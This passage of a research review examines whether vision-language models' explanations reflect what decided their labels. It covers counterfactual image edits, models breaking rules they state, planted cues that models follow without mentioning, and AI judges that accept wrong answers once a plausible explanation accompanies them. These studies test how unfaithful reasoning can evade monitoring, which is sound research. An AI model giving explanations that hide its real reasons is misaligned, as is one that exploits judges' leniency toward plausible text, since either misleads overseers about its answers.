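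People also want reasons when a model classifies images as real or AI-generated. Ji, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Explainable Fake Image Detection with Multi-Modal Large Language Models*, tested four models on 1,000 real and 1,000 generated images. The baseline prompt asked only whether the image was real or fake. Six others each told the model to explain its verdict and gave it a particular way to examine the image.

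| Prompt | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | Llama 3.2 | LLaVA-CoT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 85.2 | 76.9 | 56.1 | 59.4 |
| List common defects first | 84.6 | 77.6 | 56.1 | 59.2 |
| Examine the main regions | 84.8 | 77.6 | 59.5 | not tested |
| Look for violations of common sense | 89.6 | 70.1 | 53.1 | 60.0 |
| Study two labelled examples | 83.4 | 86.0 | 49.7 | 52.6 |
| List the object's parts and check them | 84.1 | 73.4 | 49.7 | 61.0 |
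| Compare the object with stereotypes | 88.8 | 75.3 | 58.4 | 58.6 |
| Majority vote | 92.5 | 87.8 | 63.4 | 69.7 |
| Final verdict after reading all the replies | 93.4 | 87.6 | 63.9 | 69.6 |

No prompt helped every model. The common-sense prompt raised GPT-4o's accuracy by 4.4 points but lowered GPT-4o mini's by 6.8, while the labelled examples lowered GPT-4o's by 1.8 and raised GPT-4o mini's by 9.1. A developer who tested prompts on one model could easily choose the wrong prompt for another, even one from the same company.

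Some prompts mainly changed which answer a model tended to give. With the common-sense prompt, Llama 3.2 recognised 65.0% of the generated images, up from 47.7%, but its accuracy on real images fell from 64.5% to 41.2%. Because this prompt instructs the model to look for faults, the model may report them in any picture.

Combining the prompts helped all four models. GPT-4o reached 93.4%, above the best of 24 human volunteers (86.3%) and the best conventional detector in the comparison (91.8%). A simple majority vote did almost as well as having the model read all its earlier reasoning, so most of the improvement came from pooling several verdicts. This fits the separate prompts' uneven results, since their mistakes could partly cancel out. Running the full procedure in sequence took GPT-4o about 52 seconds per image, versus 1.4 seconds for the baseline.

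### Reasoning models

Most of these results come from models that newer ones have replaced. LLaVA-1.5 dates from 2023, GPT-4o from 2024, and the Qwen and InternVL models from 2024 and 2025. Many were small, with 2 to 13 billion parameters. In tests by Jin and colleagues, small models often lost accuracy when they reasoned about logic puzzles and algorithms, while larger ones tended to gain accuracy. The losses on flowers and aircraft may therefore not occur in large current models.

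Jin and colleagues also compared six ordinary models with versions trained to reason. The five open reasoning models improved only slightly on average, perhaps because their training focused on mathematics. The commercial one, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, improved substantially across the reasoning tasks, including by 24.7% on algorithmic puzzles.

When the researchers covered essential parts of the images, reasoning models expressed more doubt about what they saw but still tended to answer. But in one example, OpenAI's o3, which can crop and enlarge an image while it reasons, zoomed in on the covered area, concluded that the necessary detail was missing and declined to answer. Re-examining the image this way could reduce both the drift towards text and the damage from an early mistake, though one example doesn't show how often it does.

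There is less evidence on models released in 2026, but Javadov and colleagues found that extended reasoning did little to reduce overconfidence in the small Gemma 4 models they tested.

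## Whether the explanation reports what decided the label

Step-by-step reasoning gives a reader more statements to compare with the photograph, but the comparison can't show whether the label depended on any of them. Researchers test this by changing the picture, asking the model to commit to a rule, or adding a misleading cue, then checking whether the explanation matches the model's behaviour. They have found many explanations that don't match. Results are more favourable in experiments that test whether explanations help an observer predict a model's next answer.

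### Editing the feature the model cites

In 2025, Ding and colleagues automated a direct test, which changes the feature a model says it relied on and asks the question again. They used 120 pairs of a photograph and a question, such as what breed a cat is or what sport a picture shows. Each pair went through five steps:

1. The model answers the question. A follow-up prompt in the same conversation asks for the reason in five or six sentences, based on the most important visual feature.
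2. A second model picks out the feature that the first one treats as decisive and writes an instruction for altering it.
3. An image editor carries out the instruction, ideally without touching the rest of the picture.
4. The first model answers the same question about the edited picture and explains its new answer.
5. The second model, now acting as a judge, gives the new answer 1 if it is consistent with the edit and 0 if not. It scores the new explanation in the same way, and the product of the two scores is the result.

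In one example, a model labeled a cat a domestic shorthair, citing its coat pattern. The editor gave the cat a Siamese pattern, with dark ears, face and tail. The model changed its answer to Siamese, cited the new pattern and scored 1. In another example, a model identified a sport as rugby, citing the oval ball. The editor replaced the ball with a round one, but the model still answered "rugby", still described the ball as oval and scored 0.

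The average scores were 0.435 for Llama 3.2 Vision, 0.504 for Pixtral, 0.556 for InternVL3, 0.559 for Qwen 2.5 VL and 0.674 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. These scores depend heavily on which model does the extraction and judging. When Qwen3-235B replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro in both roles, Gemini 2.5 Flash's score fell to 0.555, a drop half as large as the gap between the best and worst models tested. Changing the image editor moved the score by at most 0.03.

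Ding and colleagues conclude that the second model should be as capable as possible. But they replaced the extractor and the judge together, so Qwen may have written worse editing instructions, graded more strictly, or both. The judge also worked only from text, with the editing instruction but not the edited picture. If the editor had left the ball oval, the judge would have marked a correct answer wrong.

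### How an honest explanation can fail the test

The 2025 test treats each cited feature as necessary, so altering it should change the output. The test therefore rejects a correct explanation when another feature is enough to keep the output the same. In the earlier example, the label "A" requires $a$ and at least one of $b$ and $c$, so removing $b$ doesn't change the label if $a$ and $c$ are present.

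The researchers' instructions to the second model contain a case like this. A model identifies a man as a doctor from his white coat and stethoscope, and the suggested edit replaces the stethoscope with headphones. A man in a white coat could still be a doctor, but the judge's prompt describes an unchanged answer as a sign that the answer is inconsistent with the edit.

A larger follow-up, *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (Ding, Ramadwar and colleagues, 2026), corrects this. If a model identifies a car by its headlights, tyres and windscreen, and the editor removes the headlights, the model may still answer "car". The model fails the test only if its new answer lacks support in the edited picture or its new explanation still relies on the missing headlights.

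The correction has a drawback. The table applies both scoring methods to the four-feature example. It assumes that the model always explains its second answer with features still in the picture, and that the 2025 judge follows its cue about unchanged answers.

| Features cited at first | Feature removed | Label afterwards | 2025 scoring | 2026 scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ and $b$ | $a$ | Not A | Pass | Pass |
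| $a$ and $b$ | $b$ | A | Fail | Pass |
| $d$ | $d$ | A | Fail | Pass |

The feature $d$ has no effect on the label, so an explanation that cites it is false. When the edit leaves the label unchanged, the 2025 scoring fails both the true explanation and the false one, and the 2026 scoring passes both. The researchers accept that a pass shows only that the test found no inconsistency, not what caused the answer. Telling the two explanations apart would require the opposite edit, which keeps the cited features and changes everything else.

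Even under the more lenient scoring, the models often failed. The follow-up used 300 image-question pairs covering everyday scenes, driving and the positions of objects. Average scores ranged from 0.44 for Gemma 3 27B to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. All six models did better on the new answer than on the new explanation, so some of them updated the answer while still citing evidence that was no longer in the image. A program rejected edits that changed too little of the target or too much of its surroundings, which removed one source of false failures.

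The automatic scores agree well with human judgement. Two people graded 100 of the edits for Gemini 2.5 Flash and agreed on 88, and the automatic score matched their shared grade on 83 of those. But both the human grades and the automatic scores measured whether the second response fitted the edited picture, and a model can fail that test just by misperceiving the picture.

The rugby example may be a case of this. If the model mistook the round ball for an oval one and answered "rugby" for that reason, its explanation was false about the picture but faithful to what decided the label. In a small side study, Qwen3-VL 8B counted vehicle axles correctly in 69.0% of original driving photographs and 34.5% of edited ones. Edited pictures can evidently be much harder to read, so a low score on the test does not separate poor perception from unfaithful explanation.

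### Holding a model to its own rule

Nemitz and colleagues avoided most of the perception problem by using a very easy task, naming the colour of a partly coloured drawing. Besides showing that models often break their own rules about how much colour an object needs, the experiment shows how the timing of a request affects what a model says. The researchers asked for the rule at four different points:

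- in the same prompt as the picture and the colour question;
- with the picture in view, before the colour question;
- after the model had named the colour;
- before the model received the picture.

The rule a model stated often depended on the picture it was shown. For objects drawn in their usual colours, the next table shows how many percentage points the stated threshold rose as the coloured share of the drawing went from 0% to 100%. These figures are calculated from the researchers' fitted lines.

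| Model | Everything in one prompt | Picture, rule, colour | Picture, colour, rule | Rule, picture, colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 5.9 | 5.2 | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 6.2 | 6.4 | 1.1 | −1.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 20.8 | 14.8 | 16.0 | −0.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28.9 | 30.2 | 17.1 | −0.2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 53.8 | 28.8 | 18.8 | 0.0 |

The figures in the last column had to be close to zero, because a model that hasn't received the picture can't fit a rule to it. In the other columns, the larger rises mean that the model had no fixed threshold to report. It composed one when asked, and the picture influenced it. Breaking the rule is a separate fault. GPT-5-mini's threshold moved very little, yet the model broke its rule more often than not on familiar objects.

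Claude Opus 4.6 gave three thresholds and two colours for the same picture of an apple coloured 10% red, depending on when it received the picture and each question. When it received everything in one prompt, it said an apple must be at least 30% red to count as red, and called this one red. When it saw the picture before the colour question, it again chose 30%, estimated that 15–25% of the apple was red, and then called it red despite its rule. When it had to name the colour first, it answered "white" and then gave a threshold of 75%. When it stated the rule before receiving the picture, it chose 65%, overestimated the red share at 30–40%, and answered "white". Opus was the most faithful of the five models, so this example isn't representative of how often such contradictions occur.

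The timing of the request for a rule also affected the labels more generally. When the model names the colour before being asked for a rule, it is in effect responding to an answer-only prompt. For plain shapes with little to moderate colouring, models named the colour least often in this condition and most often when they had first written a rule with the shape in view. The timing made much less difference for objects in their usual colours. Asking for a rule therefore seems to shift the label mainly where the model has no strong prior about the colour.

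That expectation could completely override the picture. When a drawing had no colour, every model except Opus named a colour for 15–25% of familiar objects, and no model did so for plain shapes. Models also followed their rules less well on familiar objects in the wrong colour, such as a blue strawberry. So they weren't just using "red" loosely, in a way that might cover any apple.

The timing of the threshold question also changed people's answers. Those who stated their threshold after the drawings gave 52% on average, compared with 60% for those who stated it first, and they switched to the colour word at about 26% coverage instead of 33%.

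The comparison between people and models isn't quite fair, however. The survey asked participants at what point they would "personally" say that an object had a colour, while a prompt for the models told them to "derive a rule" for an object's colour. Opus justified its 75% threshold as an industry standard for colour detection, which reads more like a proposal for how to classify colours than a prediction of what Opus would say. A model that proposes a sensible standard and then doesn't apply it is inconsistent, but it hasn't necessarily misreported its reasons. Asking the models the survey's question would remove this ambiguity.

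Following the rule wouldn't prove that the explanation is faithful either, since a model could judge the colour by overall impression and still give a label that fits its stated threshold. A failure is much more informative. If a model states a minimum of 50% coverage and then calls an apple red at 20%, the stated minimum did not decide the label.

### Comparing what drives the answer with what drives the explanation

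Researchers can measure which parts of the input affected an explanation and whether the same parts affected the answer, rather than checking the explanation's content. Parcalabescu and Frank (2024), in *Do Vision & Language Decoders use Images and Text equally?*, did this with Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among the players who produced it. Here the players are words in the prompt and patches of the image, and the result is the probability of the text the model wrote.

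For a part $j$ of an input with $p$ parts, the Shapley value is

$$\phi_j=\sum_{S}\frac{|S|!\,(p-|S|-1)!}{p!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{j\})-v(S)\bigr],$$

where $S$ runs over all the sets of parts that don't include $j$, and $v(S)$ is the probability of the text when the model receives only the parts in $S$. The formula averages how much $j$ adds to every possible combination of the others. Because the number of combinations doubles with each extra part, the researchers estimated the values from a random sample.

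Suppose the input has just two parts, a question and an image. The probability that the model answers "yellow" is 0.1 with neither, 0.3 with the question alone, 0.2 with the image alone and 0.9 with both. The question adds 0.2 on its own and 0.7 when the image is present, so its value is the average, 0.45. The image adds 0.1 on its own and 0.6 when the question is present, so its value is 0.35. The question then accounts for 56% of the total contribution and the image for 44%.

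Parcalabescu and Frank calculated such values for the answer and again for the explanation. They then compared the two lists of contributions using cosine similarity, which is 1 if the lists are proportional, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are exact opposites. They tested four open models from 2023 and 2024, each with 7 billion parameters. Unlike the edit test, their experiment compared two kinds of request, an explanation after the answer and step-by-step reasoning before it. These are the results on 100 open questions about photographs:

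| Model | Text share: answer | Text share: explanation afterwards | Text share: step by step | Similarity: explanation afterwards | Similarity: step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BakLLaVA | 87% | 63% | 61% | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral | 97% | 69% | 71% | −0.07 | −0.09 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Vicuna | 89% | 84% | 83% | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| mPLUG-Owl3 | 85% | 83% | 83% | 0.43 | 0.34 |

All four models relied more on the image when explaining their answers than when choosing them. The researchers ask why a model would use the image to justify an answer it reached largely without it. This pattern would fit an explanation invented after the fact.

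An accurate explanation could draw on different parts of the input from the answer, so a low similarity doesn't prove that the explanation misreports what decided the answer. An explanation such as "the horse is on a city street near an intersection" contains several visual details, so the model needs the image for many of its words. It needs the image less for a short answer to the same question. The text share of the answer may also be high because removing words from the question makes it hard to answer at all.

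Neither format was clearly better. Similarity was lower with step-by-step reasoning for three of the four models, but the difference was large only for BakLLaVA and mPLUG-Owl3. In tests where the models had to pick the right caption for an image, each model's average similarity differed by at most 0.02 between formats, and three models scored slightly below zero with both. mPLUG-Owl3, the newest, did best throughout. These results don't support the idea that writing the reasoning first makes an explanation more faithful, though all four models are now old.

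### Planting a cue and reading the reasoning

If researchers know that something in the input changed the answer, they can check whether the model's explanation mentions it. In *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2025) planted cues in questions about which of two objects in a photograph was closer to the camera. They put cues in the text, such as a hint or an asterisk beside one option, and in the image, such as a written hint or a thicker box around one object.

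Each question came in two versions, with the cue pointing to the right answer in one and to the wrong answer in the other. If a model answered the first version correctly and the second incorrectly, the cue had probably changed its answer. GPT-4.1 then classified the step-by-step reasoning by whether the model openly relied on the cue, mentioned but dismissed it, or did not mention it.

Models trained to reason by reinforcement learning, such as o4-mini and Gemini 2.5, mentioned relying on cues far more often than other models, which almost never did. But even these models mentioned visual cues less often than textual ones. They hardly ever mentioned a thicker box or the left-right position of the objects, although both could change their answers. OpenAI releases only a summary of o4-mini's reasoning, so the full reasoning may have mentioned cues that the summary left out.

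Balasubramanian and colleagues also ran two image classification tests that used associations already in the photographs. In Waterbirds, the model decides whether a bird is a water bird or a land bird, and some birds appear against the wrong habitat. In CelebA, it decides whether a celebrity has blond hair, which is more common among the women. The table shows accuracy when the association helps and when it misleads, and the share of reasoning texts in which the model gave the habitat or the person's gender as a reason.

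| Model | Birds: habitat helps | Birds: habitat misleads | Cited habitat | Hair: gender helps | Hair: gender misleads | Cited gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 96% | 64% | 76% | 91% | 88% | 0% |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 97% | 49% | 41% | 94% | 88% | 0% |
| LLaVA-CoT | 95% | 36% | 94% | 94% | 87% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 96% | 85% | 87% | 93% | 86% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | 90% | 70% | 92% | 87% | 0% |

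The twelve models in the study cited habitat in 41% to 94% of cases, but none cited gender more than 1% of the time. The researchers suggest that models report using a cue when relying on it seems reasonable. Water behind a bird is good evidence that it is a water bird, but a man's gender is a poor reason to conclude that he isn't blond.

The evidence that explanations leave out the influence of gender is weaker than the contrast with habitat suggests. A misleading habitat reduced some models' correct answers by more than half, so habitat clearly affected the labels. On hair colour, the differences were at most 10 points, and one model did slightly better when gender should have misled it. The two groups also contain different photographs, so the blond men's hair may simply be harder to classify. If gender affected only a few answers, most of the explanations were right to leave it out. Matched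 pairs of pictures, with the same hair on a man and a woman, would show how often the explanations omit an influence of gender.

The reasoning sometimes shows the influence of a cue it doesn't mention. In one case, a model wrote that a refrigerator looked smaller and more distant than a door, then concluded that the refrigerator was closer. Such reversals were more common when the cue pointed to the wrong answer, so a reader could treat them as a warning sign. They appeared less often with visual cues, which made them less useful there.

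*Reasoning Dynamics and the Limits of Monitoring Modality Reliance in Vision-Language Models* (Sánchez Villegas, Lewis-Lim and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern with misleading hints. The study tested 18 models, adding hints that contradicted a mathematical diagram. The models followed the hints even when the diagram was enough to answer the question. Models trained to reason were more likely than ordinary models to mention the hint, but their long, fluent reasoning could also seem to be based on the diagram when the answer came from the hint. Ordinary models' shorter reasoning more often visibly contradicted the diagram.

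The same researchers tested whether the reasoning a model writes before its answer determines that answer. They cut the reasoning off after each step and measured the probability of each possible answer. Models often gave their final answer the highest probability before they had written anything, or within the first few steps, and the later text mostly raised that probability. Models trained to reason gained accuracy from the later steps on mathematics, but most models gained little on school science questions with pictures. So even when the explanation comes before the label, much of it may justify an answer the model had already reached.

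### The case that explanations are informative

Tests with planted cues have nothing to measure when a model ignores the cue, so they will reveal less about whether explanations are faithful as models become harder to mislead. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) proposed a test that doesn't depend on tricking the model. It checks whether reading an explanation makes someone better at predicting the model's answer to a similar case, as it should if the explanation reveals how the model decides.

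They gave 18 models short written descriptions, such as a patient's age, symptoms and test results, and asked for a yes-or-no classification and an explanation. A separate predictor model then received a second description that differed in at most two features and had to guess what the first model would answer. It guessed once without the explanation and once with it. The researchers measured the share of the possible improvement that the explanation achieved:

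$$\frac{\text{accuracy with explanation}-\text{accuracy without}}{1-\text{accuracy without}}.$$

For example, if an explanation raises a predictor's accuracy from 80% to 86%, it has removed 6 of the 20 points of error, a gain of 30%. Across 7,000 pairs of descriptions, the average gain for each of the 18 models that wrote explanations was between 11% and 37%.

This result is hard to reconcile with the view that self-explanations don't reflect what decided the label. It is compatible with the earlier finding by Mayne, Kearns and colleagues that models rarely identify the smallest change that would reverse their prediction, because a model may be able to report that age mattered without being able to report the exact age at which its answer would change.

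But an explanation can be useful without coming from the model's knowledge of its own reasons. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) points out that people may predict a model's answer from their general knowledge rather than from the explanation. Measuring the gain over a guess made without the explanation partly addresses this. Mayne and colleagues also replaced each explanation with one written by a model from another family that had given the same answer. The gain fell by only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. In the GPT-5 family, for example, it was 35.9% with the models' own explanations and 31.7% with the substitutes.

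The researchers take the difference as evidence that models have some access to their own decision-making. It was positive for all five model families, which supports this interpretation. However, roughly nine tenths of the gain remained when another model wrote the explanation. That part of the gain could come from a sensible account of which features usually matter, for example in heart disease. Such an account could still be true of the original model if the two models decide in similar ways, but the test doesn't show that the model was reporting on itself.

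Depending on the model, about 6% to 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong guess. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men rather than swerve into four women, citing the principle that it should not take active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. A reader who believed the stated principle would have predicted that it would let the car continue.

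*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) describes a similar test with human users as well as AI judges, and Mayne and colleagues report that it also had positive results. Both experiments used only text. A version for images could show an observer one labelled photograph with the model's explanation, then ask how the model would label a similar photograph. This test would need natural pairs of photographs that differ in a few known features, which are much harder to find than comparable rows in a table.

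### Is consistency enough?

None of these tests observes the process that produced the label. Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, argue that such tests measure only self-consistency, meaning whether a model's outputs agree with each other. A model could use different internal processes to produce its answers and its explanations, yet still be consistent because it learned both from human texts in which answers and reasons agree. They consider consistency necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient.

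Balasubramanian and colleagues point out that a model can hold inconsistent beliefs and still explain each answer faithfully. Suppose a model relies on coat length for one cat and paw colour for the next, and correctly reports this each time. An observer who expected the first explanation to apply to the second cat would wrongly judge it unfaithful.

The tests also give conflicting results for the same model. Parcalabescu and Frank (2024) ran several tests that alter a model's step-by-step reasoning. Three of them cut the reasoning short, insert a mistake or replace the text with dots, and count the model as faithful if its answer changes. Another rewords the reasoning and counts the model as unfaithful if its answer changes. On open questions about photographs, LLaVA-NeXT-Vicuna scored 100% on the first three tests and 0% on the rewording test.

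The contradiction probably comes from how the tests compare answers. With open questions, a model can give the same answer in different words, and a program may count any new wording as a changed answer. That would produce this pattern of full marks on tests that reward a changed answer and zero on tests that penalize one. When the model had to choose between two captions, which made its answers easy to compare, its average scores on the same four tests were between 48% and 57%. Image classification from a fixed list of labels also makes answers easy to compare, so it would suit these tests better than open questions.

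Javadov and colleagues accept the objection but limit what they claim. A model's statement that a poster wouldn't change its answer is a prediction about its own behaviour, which researchers can check without knowing anything about its internal process. How much the objection matters depends on what the reader wants from an explanation. A biologist who wants to know whether a model will mislabel the next albatross can learn a good deal from behavioural tests, but those tests can't rule out a hidden influence for an auditor, because the model may behave consistently in every case the auditor tries.

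An inconsistency is usually more informative than a pass, if researchers can rule out misperception, random variation and a faulty judge. Nemitz and colleagues came closest to doing so, because they knew exactly how much of each drawing was coloured and had checked how well the models could estimate that share. However, three of the five models tended to overestimate it, which may explain some of the cases in which they broke their rules.

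### Which tests varied the request

Few of these experiments involved image classification, and fewer still compared ways of asking for an explanation.

| Study | Task | Requests compared |
|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues, 2025 | Open questions about photographs, a few of them asking for a class | None |
| Ding and colleagues, 2026 | Questions about everyday scenes, driving and spatial relations | None |
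| Nemitz and colleagues | Naming the colour of a drawing | Four timings of a request for a rule |
| Parcalabescu and Frank, 2024 | Open questions about photographs, and choosing captions | Explanation after the answer, or step-by-step reasoning before it |
| Balasubramanian and colleagues | Questions about depth, and classification of birds and hair colour | Step-by-step reasoning with and without worked examples |
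| Sánchez Villegas and colleagues | Mathematics, physics and science questions with images | None |
| Mayne and colleagues | Classification from written descriptions | Several wordings, with the same overall result |

None of these studies compared a prose justification with a feature list, if-then rules or axioms. Quiles-Ramírez and colleagues found differences between these formats in how good the explanations look to a judge, but a format could score well on that measure while making explanations less faithful.

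If-then rules would be the easiest of these formats to test. The rule "IF paws = white THEN Birman" predicts how the model would label the cat if its paws were white, which the feature list "long coat; dark paws" does not. Researchers could therefore whiten the paws in the photograph and compare the new label with the rule, without a judge to interpret the result. To compare formats fairly, they would need to use the same edits for every format. In the tests by Ding and colleagues, the edits depend on which features the model cites, so a format that led models to cite more conspicuous features might score better only because those features are easier to edit and to see.

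## How explanations are graded, and what misleads the grader

Having a second model grade an explanation takes far less work than editing photographs and rerunning the first model. The experiment on explanation formats used an AI judge, so its results on explanation quality depend on how well that judge grades. The judge's grades matched people's fairly well on some criteria and poorly on others. In tests, other AI judges accepted wrong answers more readily when a sensible-sounding explanation came with them.

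### What the judge receives and returns

The judge in the experiment by Quiles-Ramírez and colleagues received the query image, the explanation and a written scale for each of the nine criteria in a single prompt. It returned nine whole-number scores without comments, so a reader can't tell why an explanation got a 3 instead of a 4.

None of the nine criteria measures faithfulness. The judge grades a finished text and never runs the classifying model again, so its grades don't show whether the listed features affected the label. It could give the misleading albatross explanation full marks for accuracy. The researchers defined a criterion for whether a model names the same features when it repeats the task, but they left it for future work. That criterion would measure only stability, because a model could give the same false reason every time.

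### How well the judge agreed with people

Three researchers graded 192 of the 4,608 explanations on the same scales, with two grading each explanation. They drew three explanations at random for every combination of format, model and image collection, and made sure at least one of the three had a wrong label if any in that combination did.

They compared the judge's scores with the average human scores using Spearman's rank correlation, which considers only the order of the scores. Suppose people give four explanations 5, 4, 3 and 2, and the judge gives them 4, 3, 2 and 1. The judge is always a point stricter, but the order is the same, so the correlation is 1. For $n$ items without ties, where $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of item $i$, the formula is

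$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

If the judge swapped the middle two explanations, the differences would be 0, 1, −1 and 0, and the correlation would fall to 0.8.

| Criterion | Rank correlation with people | Average gap in points |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 0.741 | 0.67 |
| Comprehensibility | 0.732 | 0.28 |
| Instruction following | 0.729 | 0.56 |
| Local discriminativeness | 0.656 | 0.87 |
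| Coherence | 0.624 | 0.56 |
| Specificity | 0.607 | 0.65 |
| Conciseness | 0.498 | 0.20 |
| No invented details | 0.376 | 0.47 |
| Counting | 0.234 | 0.87 |

Quiles-Ramírez and colleagues attribute the low correlations for conciseness and invented details to a ceiling effect, which occurs when nearly every score is close to the maximum. Suppose people give nine out of ten explanations a 5 and one a 4. The judge does the same but gives the 4 to a different explanation. The two agree exactly on eight explanations and differ by one point on the other two, yet the rank correlation is −0.11 because they ranked different explanations last.

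The judge and the people graded conciseness similarly, differing by only 0.2 points on average. The comparison with people is less reassuring for invented details. Over the whole experiment, the judge deducted an average of about 0.4 points for them, slightly less than its average disagreement with people in the sample. The judge may be right that inventions are rare, but the comparison gives little reason to trust it about which explanations contain them. Averaging over a thousand explanations per format evens out random mistakes, but it would not correct a tendency to overlook inventions in one format more than in another.

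Counting has a different problem. The researchers say that even the human graders found it difficult to count visual elements consistently.

The higher correlations may also be inflated. The scoring page showed people, in green or red, whether the label was correct. At least 50 of the 192 explanations in the sample (about a quarter) had a wrong label, compared with 8% of all the explanations. People who know that a label is wrong may give its explanation a lower score, and a judge that recognises the cat may do the same. They would then agree on local discriminativeness without having assessed the reasons.

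The researchers also pooled all four formats when calculating the correlations. The judge scored axioms much lower than the other formats on coverage, comprehensibility and instruction following, the three criteria with the highest correlations. If people also scored axioms lower, that alone would produce some correlation, even if the judge and the people disagreed about which explanations within each format were better.

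The researchers did not report how well the human graders agreed, because different pairs had graded different mixes of formats. Without that figure, it is hard to tell whether 0.656 is close to the best any grader could achieve. One of the three human graders gave consistently higher scores than the other two, which explains part of the average gap on local discriminativeness.

### A second judge, with and without the examples

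The main judge never received the labelled example images, so it couldn't check a statement such as "unlike the other examples, this flower has broader petals". To find out whether this mattered, Quiles-Ramírez and colleagues had a second model, Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking, grade the explanations twice, once with only the query image and once with the examples as well. They compared the 3,504 cases in which the main judge and both runs of the second judge produced usable scores.

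The second judge's average score for local discriminativeness changed by only 0.05 points when it received the examples, and its scores with and without them had a rank correlation of 0.627. The researchers conclude that the examples do not meaningfully change the order. But a correlation of 0.627 allows considerable reordering. Some of it may be ordinary variation between runs, and grading the explanations twice with identical input would show how much.

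Changing the judge made a larger difference. With only the query image, the two judges' rankings correlated at 0.536 for local discriminativeness, 0.339 for invented details and 0.169 for counting. The researchers think the two models apply different criteria for what counts as a countable feature, and they advise caution with the counting scores.

Only 497 of the 3,504 cases were axioms, compared with about 1,000 for each of the other formats, because the second judge often ran out of tokens working through the formal symbols before it wrote any scores. The remaining axioms are probably the shorter and simpler ones, which may make the judges appear to agree on axioms more than they really do, so the researchers base their main conclusions on the other three formats.

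Their figures don't support their claim that leaving out the axioms considerably improves agreement between the second judge's two runs on conciseness, instruction following and coherence. The correlation rises from 0.32 to 0.37 for conciseness, but falls slightly for instruction following, from 0.34 to 0.30, and for coherence, from 0.50 to 0.48. Axioms therefore aren't the main reason the judge is inconsistent on these criteria.

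### What a plausible explanation does to a judge

All these graders had read the explanation, so comparing them can't show whether it misled them. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* by giving 14 models the same image, question and answer with and without an explanation.

The main test had 180 questions about medical images, charts and pictures that tend to make models invent details. GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model, had answered 84 correctly and 96 incorrectly. The judges weren't given the right answers and had to decide from the image whether each of the model's answers was definitely incorrect, probably incorrect, probably correct or definitely correct. The researchers counted the first two verdicts as rejecting the answer and the other two as accepting it.

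The same small model wrote the explanations. Some were plain justifications written after the answer, and some were step-by-step reasoning produced with it. Others were rewritten to persuade, using 41 techniques that ranged from citing experts to making threats. The two controls were an empty explanation, which used phrases such as "key visual elements" without mentioning anything specific, and a mismatched explanation, which came from another question of the same type.

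| What came with the answer | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 42.4% | 23.3% |
| Plain justification | 29.7% | 12.6% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 28.6% | 11.7% |
| Persuasive argument | 29.9% | 12.6% |
| Empty explanation | 45.5% | 25.1% |
| Mismatched explanation | 74.5% | 54.0% |

A plain justification lowered the rate at which judges rejected wrong answers by 12.7 points, about as much as a deliberately persuasive argument did. Extra rhetoric made no difference. Three models rated how much each of the 41 techniques relied on rhetoric, and their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.00 with the techniques' effect on the judges.

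A plausible explanation could change even a confident verdict. When a judge had called a wrong answer "definitely incorrect" without seeing an explanation, it accepted the same answer 36–39% of the time once a plausible explanation was added, compared with 10% for an empty explanation.

The controls show that extra text makes judges lenient only if it supports the answer. With mismatched explanations, the judges rejected more than half of the correct answers, even though their instructions were to check the answer against the image. They seem to have graded partly on how well the explanation fit the answer.

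### Readier to accept, not better or worse at telling

Because the judges accepted more right answers as well as more wrong ones, Cai and colleagues used signal detection theory to find out what had changed. The theory treats each answer as giving the judge an impression of how wrong it is. Wrong answers give a stronger impression on average, but the two groups overlap. The judge rejects an answer when the impression exceeds some threshold. Discriminability, $d'$, is the distance between the average impressions of wrong and right answers, and the criterion, $c$, describes where the threshold lies. If $R_w$ and $R_r$ are the shares of wrong and right answers that the judge rejects, then

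$$d'=z(R_w)-z(R_r),\qquad c=\tfrac12\,[z(R_w)+z(R_r)],$$

where $z$ converts a share into the corresponding point on a standard normal curve. A lower $c$ means that the judge accepts answers more readily.

Applying the formulas to the average rates in the table gives $d'=0.54$ and $c=-0.46$ without an explanation, and $d'=0.61$ and $c=-0.84$ with a plain justification. The threshold fell substantially, while discriminability barely changed. Cai and colleagues calculated both for each judge separately and found average changes of −0.39 in the threshold and +0.04 in discriminability. The 95% interval for the change in discriminability runs from −0.16 to +0.26, so the explanations may have moderately helped or hurt the judges' ability to tell right from wrong.

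Most of this doesn't show in overall accuracy, which fell only from 58.3% to between 56.4% and 56.7%, because the judges' gains on right answers nearly made up for their losses on wrong ones. If only 8% of the answers had been wrong, as in the experiment on formats, the same average rates would have had plain justifications raising accuracy from about 74% to 83%, even though the judges caught fewer errors. Cai and colleagues therefore recommend reporting results for right and wrong answers separately.

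### Which judges resisted

The eight open models lost the most, about 20 points on average. Qwen3-VL 8B, for example, rejected 40.6% of wrong answers when they came without an explanation and 12.5% when they came with step-by-step reasoning. Four of the six commercial models lost between 4 and 13 points, depending on the model and the kind of explanation.

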